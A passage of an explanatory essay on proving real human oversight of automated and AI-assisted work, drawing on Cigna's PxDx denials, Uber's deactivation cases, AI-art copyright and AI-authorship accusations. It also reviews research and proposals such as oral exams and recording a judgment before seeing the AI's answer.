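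| US bills and laws that Khan describes | In some | Independent evidence or investigation in a few | None |

The lack of a minimum review time is probably sensible, because people can easily meet one by leaving a document open. But it means that a review lasting a second or two is not automatically unlawful, so people have to argue about what it proves.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay in a letter that called the test "not medically necessary". The letter was signed by one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that this medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

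The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each billed procedure, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it was not, a medical director signed off the denial, usually as part of a batch. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

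Cigna called the report a mischaracterisation. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code matching that involves no algorithms or AI, applies to about 50 low-cost procedures and is used only after treatment. According to the company, 94% of the claims that go through the process are paid automatically, and doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna Healthcare (2023) also stressed that the purpose was to speed up payments.

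Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a person can rubber-stamp the output of a simple lookup table as easily as that of a language model. The 94% figure doesn't help Cigna much either, because it describes claims that the software paid without a doctor, while the dispute is about what doctors did with the rest. Cigna says medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, but it doesn't describe the review.

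Cigna also gave ProPublica four examples of alleged mischaracterisations and omissions, but did not dispute the 1.2-second figure in any of them. According to ProPublica, the examples concerned whether Cigna was denying care or payment, whether doctors had incentives to deny claims, who kept the savings, and whether the process covered all claims.

### What an average can prove

An average of 1.2 seconds over 300,000 claims comes to 100 hours of work. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on one-minute reviews, they could have given a full minute to only 6,000 claims, or 2%. The average therefore rules out careful individual review for nearly all claims, however unevenly the doctors divided their time.

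The number of claims is damning even if the company's software measured review times badly. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent eight hours on each of the roughly 40 working days doing nothing but PxDx denials, she would have had about 9.5 seconds per claim.

Neither calculation proves what happened to van Terheyden's own claim, because a batch record has no separate time for each decision. If a doctor submits a batch of 50 denials after one minute, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim, but she may have spent 50 seconds on one of them and never looked at the others. If nothing made his claim stand out, there was at most a 2% chance that it received a minute's attention, which is strong evidence that it did not.

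How the system worked is better evidence about an individual claim. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not see patient records in this process. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, defended it as a way to avoid needless expense but also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the denials. If these accounts are right, a medical director could not have caught an error that appeared only in the patient's record, however long she spent on the claim.

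A fast denial can still be correct. Software may not need human help to detect that a procedure doesn't match a diagnosis, and Cigna can argue that experts exercised their judgment when they wrote the list. An independent reviewer eventually found van Terheyden's test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But he is one unusually persistent patient, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so we can't tell from successful appeals how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

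### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) takes the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm the figure. It also cites a promise in Cigna's insurance policies that "a Medical Director" would decide whether treatment was medically necessary.

Cigna replied that its doctors used PxDx, so a medical director did make each decision. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on 31 March 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In the judge's view, the wording of the plan does not let Cigna leave the decision to software and have a medical director merely "push the button". Under that reading, a doctor's click is not enough, because the plan requires a doctor to make the decision.

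The ruling allowed some claims to proceed but did not find that Cigna had done what the patients alleged. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. The court dismissed the separate claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. A claim under California's unfair competition law survived for some patients. The claim relies on a state rule that only a competent licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary (quoted in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025).

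A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients. The patients argued that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence. Relying on Cigna's records, the court concluded that PxDx had not processed these three patients' claims, so they could not sue over it.

A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, had said that a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, and partly for that reason the court ruled that his state-law claim was too late. A month later, in its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied having sent the letter he described. Cigna also denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted that it has used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

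As of late August 2026, the court had not decided whether doctors really reviewed the claims. The *Joint Stipulation and (Proposed) Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) names two remaining plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, with arguments on that request continuing into March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

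### Uber's risk team

An Amsterdam appeal court had already examined a company's claim of human review in much more detail. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR would apply.

According to BDK Advokati's legal analysis, *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its fraud-detection software first looked for suspicious patterns using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud.

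On 4 April 2023, the court found this insufficient for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than a symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation.

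The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. The interview was good evidence that someone had paid attention to the individual case, and it gave the driver a chance to change the outcome. It was weaker evidence of genuine judgment, because the interviewer may have already decided.

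The contrast between the drivers shows why a protocol is poor evidence of what happened, since employees may not follow a rule requiring them to examine other facts. Notes from one case, or a count of the software warnings the team rejected, would have been evidence of how the team applied the rule.

In Dutch civil cases, the party that makes a claim normally has to prove it, but the GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether this partly reverses the burden of proof. In practice, the drivers could hardly have proved what happened inside Uber's risk team, and Uber lost on this point because its explanation lacked detail.

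Uber also had to tell the three drivers more about the automated decisions, because the court rejected its argument that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. A court later ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*.

The dispute over Uber's human reviews has continued elsewhere. In *Automated decisions*, the French data protection authority CNIL reports that Uber was fined nearly €825 million over automated decisions to disconnect drivers, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them. The Dutch regulator, which handled the case, said a computer had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations.

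### A recording of an image being made

Copyright disputes deal more directly with human influence. American copyright protects only human authorship, so someone who claims copyright in an image made with AI has to show what they contributed.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", an image by Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke. The office had at first refused. Keirsey had started with a generated image. About 35 times, he selected part of it, had the software fill that part with something new, and chose which result to keep. Invoke supplied a time-lapse recording of this process when it asked the office to reconsider.

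The office then accepted that the image contained enough human authorship in the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Copyright covers that composition, but not the individual pieces the software generated.

The recording was useful because the finished image could not show how it was made. Someone might get a similar picture from a single prompt, and the office holds that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control. The time-lapse showed a long series of decisions, each of which visibly changed the picture. Like Zach's 26 saved versions, it was good evidence of influence because another person could follow the choices and see their effects.

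This registration doesn't prove that a recording always works. The office relied on material from the applicant, and a court could still disagree. Invoke sells the kind of tool that Keirsey used, so it had a commercial interest in showing that such images can qualify. A screen recording also can't rule out that somebody else, or a chatbot, suggested the changes.

The question in Keirsey's case also differs from the one about Cigna's doctors, because he had to show that he had shaped an image, not that he would have noticed an error in it.

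### A novel without an accepted record

In July 2026, suspicion that a novel had been written with AI ended a large book deal before anyone had produced a record showing whether it was. Jerry Falade's first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, had attracted bids from 14 publishers and a two-book offer reported at $2 million to $2.5 million. Then people who had read the manuscript began to say it looked like AI writing, and within days his agents withdrew it.

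Falade says he did not use AI and that the accusations are false. He also told a reporter that nobody had asked him anything when the rumours began.

Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, summarises the reported evidence against the manuscript as sentences built on "this, not that", odd metaphors and a flat style. This evidence is weak because many human writers have the same habits. The trade magazine The Bookseller reported a further reason, that parts of Falade's account changed at a meeting on 29 July. A changed account can justify more questions, but people misremember how they wrote a long book, and the public reports don't establish what changed.

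The author's agents at first accepted his assurances, then withdrew the book when they could not substantiate them. An agent who handled foreign rights said they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". Being unable to confirm that he wrote it unaided does not prove that he had help. The agency had not published any drafts, version history or detector results by the time Illingworth wrote in August.

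Illingworth advises writers to keep dated drafts and version histories, because nobody can create three weeks of edits after an accusation arrives. The precaution is sensible, although imitation-typing software could produce a false history in advance. It also puts the burden of answering other people's suspicion on writers, and some writers may bear more of it than others. Falade has said that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or disrupted that year after suspicions of AI use.

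In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after an investigation into AI use. Ballard says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier version used AI without her knowledge. Even a complete version history, which could show when any AI-generated passages entered the manuscript, might not show what she knew about them.

### Who had to prove what

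| Case | Who had to provide proof | Record that mattered most | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Patients must prove their case at trial; the court assumed most allegations were true at first | The policy's wording, and missing PxDx letters for three patients | A sign-off supports presence; the reported average is strong evidence against individual attention |
| Uber | In practice, Uber | An interview with one driver, and no comparable record for three others | Attention, and an opportunity to influence the outcome |
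| American cheese image | The applicant | A time-lapse recording | Influence |
| Falade's novel | In effect, the author | None that both sides accepted | Nothing conclusive about origin |

The rules about proof mattered most where records were poor. Uber held the evidence about its own reviewers and lost in three drivers' cases because it produced too little of it. Falade's agents did not have to prove anything in court before withdrawing his book, so the missing evidence counted against him. In the Cigna case, the patients needed legal powers to obtain the company's documents, because insured people see the denial letter but not the log behind it.

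Those documents could show how often medical directors overruled PxDx and approved a claim it had marked for denial, which would be more useful than the 1.2-second figure. A very low rate would not be enough by itself to show rubber-stamping, because the software might nearly always have been right. But suppose independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,000 denials with the full patient records and found that Cigna should have paid 100 of them. If the medical directors had overruled almost none of the software's denials, the two findings together would be much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the speed of their clicks.

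## Asking people to explain the work

If a log doesn't show whether Ruth checked the sales report, her manager can ask her. Ruth would say that she compared the total with last quarter's. Tomas might say the same without having done it, and might even believe it. The value of the answer depends on what the manager asks, because people may understand a report but forget who wrote which part, or remember it in detail without knowing what would make it wrong.

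### Judging one's own contribution

In *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution*, Treuillier and Lalanne (2026) studied how accurately people judge their own part in AI-assisted writing, which they call authorship calibration. Their data came from CoAuthor, a public collection of writing sessions in which people could accept or ignore suggestions from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Writers who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their authorship, while those who used it less were more accurate. *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites two earlier studies that also found differences between people's claimed and measured contributions.

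This pattern could appear even if AI had no effect on self-knowledge. Suppose every writer answers "85% mine" out of habit. A writer who typed 90% of the text is wrong by five percentage points, and one who typed 40% is wrong by 45. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust a heavy AI user's estimate, but it is weaker evidence that using AI makes people worse at estimating.

Calibration also requires a true figure to compare the estimate with, and Zach's essay showed how much that figure depends on what one counts. One line of research estimates a person's contribution by how well their prompt predicts the final text. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, showed that this score is easy to manipulate. They kept each document fixed and changed only whether the scoring model had access to certain identifiers. Including the identifiers raised every document's score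 by a third to a half of the full scale, because the method gives most credit for rare strings, whatever they mean.

They also proved a limit on any method that sees only the transcript of a person's exchange with the AI. Suppose an instruction accounts for 60% of a report's content, and either the person or another chatbot could have written it. The person's contribution through that instruction is 60% in the first case and nothing in the second, but the transcript is the same in both. The safest estimate is 30%, which is wrong by 30 points either way, or half of the contribution in dispute.

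### What people remember

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and elaborate on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants were asked to identify which ideas and texts had involved AI. They were less likely to be right about work done with AI and did worst when the AI had helped with only the idea or only the elaboration. An honest overseer could therefore give a false account of who wrote a paragraph, especially in work done partly with AI, which firms are most likely to ask about.

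A much better-known experiment tested memory of the text itself. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

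Milan Stankovic and colleagues (2026) published a comment on that study, raising concerns about its small sample, analysis of brain activity, inconsistencies in the reported results and reproducibility. The gap in quoting is probably too large to be due to chance. But quoting is a narrow test, and Ruth could fail it while knowing that the total was right. It makes sense to question overseers soon after they approve something, with the document in front of them, so that the questions test understanding more than memory.

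### Written reasons

A firm could require a written reason for each approval. Tomas might type "Figures reviewed and consistent with last quarter" and paste it into every later form. Ruth might do the same, because the sentence is true of every sound report she checks. Repeated wording is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and a chatbot may have written reasons that differ from form to form.

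A better form would ask for a checkable detail that differs from report to report, such as the largest change since last quarter and its cause. Tomas could still have an AI fill it in, so the firm would know that somebody or something had compared the figures, but not that Tomas had.

People can invent reasons for a decision without realizing it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Overseers may do better with accounts than participants did with faces, but the experiment shows that people can fluently explain a decision they never made.

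Universities have a similar problem with forms on which students declare their AI use. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), part of a research project that included a survey of 1,055 students, warns that these declarations may be making things worse and that incoherent AI policies consistently punish the most conscientious students. A student who honestly declares AI use invites questions that a dishonest student can avoid by leaving the form blank.

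The timing of the request seems to matter. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. The students in Wonkhe's research fit this pattern. Those who expected to have to demonstrate their understanding said they used AI to test themselves, generate counter-arguments and check their reasoning. These are the students' own accounts, so they may be somewhat flattering.

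### The return of oral examinations

Between June and September 2026, the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and the sector body Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. The regulator's report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills the assessments are meant to test. It also concludes that a university usually can't prove whether a student followed its AI policy. These conclusions come from conversations and published literature rather than a controlled test, so they don't show how often students use AI this way.

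The report advises that secure assessments, designed to prevent AI use, will often be the most effective. Options include oral questioning, closed-book exams and presentations. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes this advice as a push for in-person exams. Some business schools have already brought back oral defences, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

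Oral questioning can reveal that people do not understand work they have submitted. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025), by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University and Konstantinos Rizakos, describes students who had handed in thoughtful, well-structured work but could not explain basic choices in it after two follow-up questions. The observation comes from one course, and the paper does not report how many students struggled or why.

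They then had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each. It cost about $15 in total, or 42 cents per student. Having two people examine each student would have taken 30 hours of staff time in total, or 250 hours for a course of 300. But the language models that marked the transcripts disagreed at first. One gave an average of about 17 out of 20 and another about 13, though their marks moved closer after they were given one another's marks. In a survey afterwards, 83% of respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one, although 70% agreed that it tested their actual understanding.

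Human examiners are not perfectly consistent either. Val Wass and colleagues (2003), in *Achieving acceptable reliability in oral examinations*, analysed the results of 896 British doctors who had taken two 20-minute orals, each with two examiners. Real differences between the doctors accounted for 41% of the variation in scores, the topics for 32%, and examiners and general error for the remaining 27%. The two orals together had a reliability of 0.65, where 1 means that another set of topics would rank the doctors in the same order. Doubling the time would raise it to 0.78.

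The standard formula behind such projections, applied in the other direction, gives a reliability of only about 0.19 for five minutes, which would be far too low for ranking employees by general ability. A manager who asks about a single page has a much easier task, because five minutes can cover most of what matters on it.

### Who is at a disadvantage

An examiner can easily mistake fluent speech for understanding. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking fluency will penalise students who stammer. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities risk rewarding speaking skills they don't teach. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) raises a similar concern about students who think slowly and write well, though Goldbach sells software for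 documenting the writing process, which competes with oral exams.

An oral exam without AI may disadvantage students who work in a second language. It takes away a tool that the Office for Students suggests may particularly help them learn, and it adds the strain of answering aloud.

The experimental evidence is more reassuring than these warnings, but limited. In *Oral versus written assessments*, Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) randomly assigned 99 students to answer the same biology questions aloud or in writing. Those who answered aloud got clearly better marks, and the study found no evidence that oral tests disadvantaged any particular group, though students tended to be more nervous about them. About one adult in a hundred stammers, so a study of 99 students could show little about people who do.

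An examiner can help anxious speakers by marking the content of answers rather than their delivery, allowing long pauses, and letting people write or calculate. Giving out the questions in advance would also help, but it would let everyone prepare answers with a chatbot.

### A replay as the start of a conversation

A record of how a text was written can suggest questions to ask its writer. *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible* (Gortmaker, 2026) describes using Process Feedback, a browser extension that analyses drafting and revision patterns in Google Docs. Over two years, in small seminars and a lecture course with 70 students, Gortmaker has used it for grading, a classroom activity and conversations with students about their writing. He considers oral exams promising but suspects they work only for teachers with lighter loads.

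Davalos and Zhang had recommended using their timelines in much the same way. If the replay shows that a student deleted a whole paragraph on Tuesday, a teacher can ask what was wrong with it. A student who wrote the essay may have an interesting answer, while one who used a typing simulator may not know the paragraph existed. But honest writers also forget, as the memory experiment showed, so the teacher should ask another question if the student can't answer.

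Gortmaker's account is one teacher's experience, and he can't know how many students deceived him. Goldbach goes further and calls an essay's draft history the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. That may be true of paraphrasing tools, but other software already on sale produces false typing histories.

### Prepared answers and borrowed arguments

An interview a week after an approval gives Tomas time to prepare. He could paste the report into a chatbot, ask for the ten most likely questions and learn the answers. In a video call, he could read them off a second screen. If he prepares thoroughly, he will understand the report by the interview, but the firm wanted him to understand it before he approved it.

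Unannounced questions immediately after an approval would leave little time for this. If the firm asked five minutes of questions about a random 5% of its 2,000 approvals, the interviews would take just over eight hours a year, plus the time to prepare the questions. Overseers wouldn't know which approvals the firm would pick, so they would have some reason to understand all of them.

People can also explain a text well without having shaped it. A student can study a generated essay until she can defend every sentence. The Irish Times' *Students suspected of AI misuse to face in-person interviews under new recommendations* (2025) describes an Irish report that advises institutions to set up an oral safeguard for demonstrating authorship "directly", and to let its outcome take precedence. That gives the interview too much weight, because it can directly show only what the student understands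 that day.

The OIA, the ombuds body for student complaints in England and Wales, takes a more careful position. Its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* accepts that a university may hold a viva, or oral examination, to test whether a student understands the work they submitted. But the university still has to prove misconduct and should weigh a range of evidence. A poor viva alone would be weak proof, because a nervous student may fail to explain an essay she wrote herself.

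Authorship is not in question for an overseer like Ruth, so an interview can test most of what her employer needs to know.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A firm can have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, instead of asking them to explain the decision afterwards. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. One version made participants answer before seeing the advice, another delayed the advice, and a third made them request it. Taken together, the three versions made people less likely to accept wrong advice than simply showing them the advice with an explanation. People still accepted some wrong advice, and they gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most.

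Answering first may simply make people more stubborn. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not slow them down.

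Whether that kind of independence improves decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and answering first makes a reviewer reject an extra 10% of its answers, right and wrong alike. She avoids at most five errors and rejects 95 correct answers. When a reviewer disagrees with a good system, she should therefore check the source rather than simply prefer her own first answer.

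The method suits a diagnosis better than a long document, since few overseers would write a whole report before reading the AI's. Ruth could instead note the total she expects and the main risks she would look for. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people who write supportive messages to others with mental health problems, participants who first expressed what they wanted to say often described the work as collaborative. When the AI wrote most of the message first, two described their role as closer to proofreading. These impressions come from interviews and don't show which messages were better.

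A first judgment is also useful as a record, because the AI's draft could not have influenced it. Tomas could enter last quarter's total every time without thinking, but over a year the firm could compare each overseer's estimates with the final figures. If Ruth's estimates were consistently closer than last quarter's totals, that would be good evidence that she knew the business, although she would still have to use that knowledge when she read the draft.

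### Five minutes with an analyst

Suppose Amira, an analyst at a bank, has just approved a one-page AI-drafted brief. It recommends lending a bakery chain another £2 million and gives these facts:

- Revenue rose from £40 million to £46 million, and £4 million of the increase came from a rival that the chain bought.
- Operating profit rose from £6.0 million to £6.2 million.
- The loan would raise the chain's debt from £16 million to £18 million, and its debt may not exceed three times its operating profit.

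Her manager asks five questions, with about a minute for each. Amira can keep the page and use a calculator.

| Question | Answer from someone who has only read the page | Answer from someone who understands it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the brief recommend? | Lend another £2 million | Lend another £2 million |
| How fast did the original business grow? | 15% | 5%, because the chain bought £4 million of the £6 million |
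| How far could profit fall before the debt broke the limit? | The debt is within the limit | By £0.2 million, or about 3% |
| Suppose £0.5 million of the profit came from selling a warehouse. Would you still approve? | Yes, profit would only be a little lower | No, because £18 million is more than three times £5.7 million |
| What did you check, and where? | I went through the figures | I found the purchase price and the rival's sales in the annual report |

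The question about the recommendation doesn't separate the two. *When AI writes the doctoral thesis* (Storey, 2026) argues that confirmatory questions like this one let candidates repeat what they have read, and that examiners should ask exploratory questions instead. HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* similarly looks for people who can identate where an AI's reasoning fails, construct a better argument and defend it under questioning. The warehouse question comes closest to the definition of genuine judgment, because Amira has to say what she would have done with a seriously flawed brief.

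Suppose that 80% of analysts who understand a brief get each of the three calculation questions right, compared with 20% of those who don't. If the answers are independent, an analyst who doesn't understand the brief is 64 times as likely to get all three wrong as one who does. If 5% of approvals come from analysts who didn't understand the brief, three wrong answers raise the probability that an approver didn't understand it to about 77%.

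Now suppose that 5% of the analysts who understand the brief panic when questioned and get all three wrong. The ratio falls from 64 to about 9, and the probability to about 32%. So before drawing any conclusion from a bad interview, the manager should let Amira answer in writing or try again later.

Good answers show that an analyst can judge the brief, but not that she did so before approving it. A capable analyst who had approved it unread could read one page within a minute and work out the rest during the interview. The question about what she checked is more useful here. If Amira names a page of the annual report, her manager can look for the figure there, and the bank's log may show whether she opened the report before she clicked "approve".
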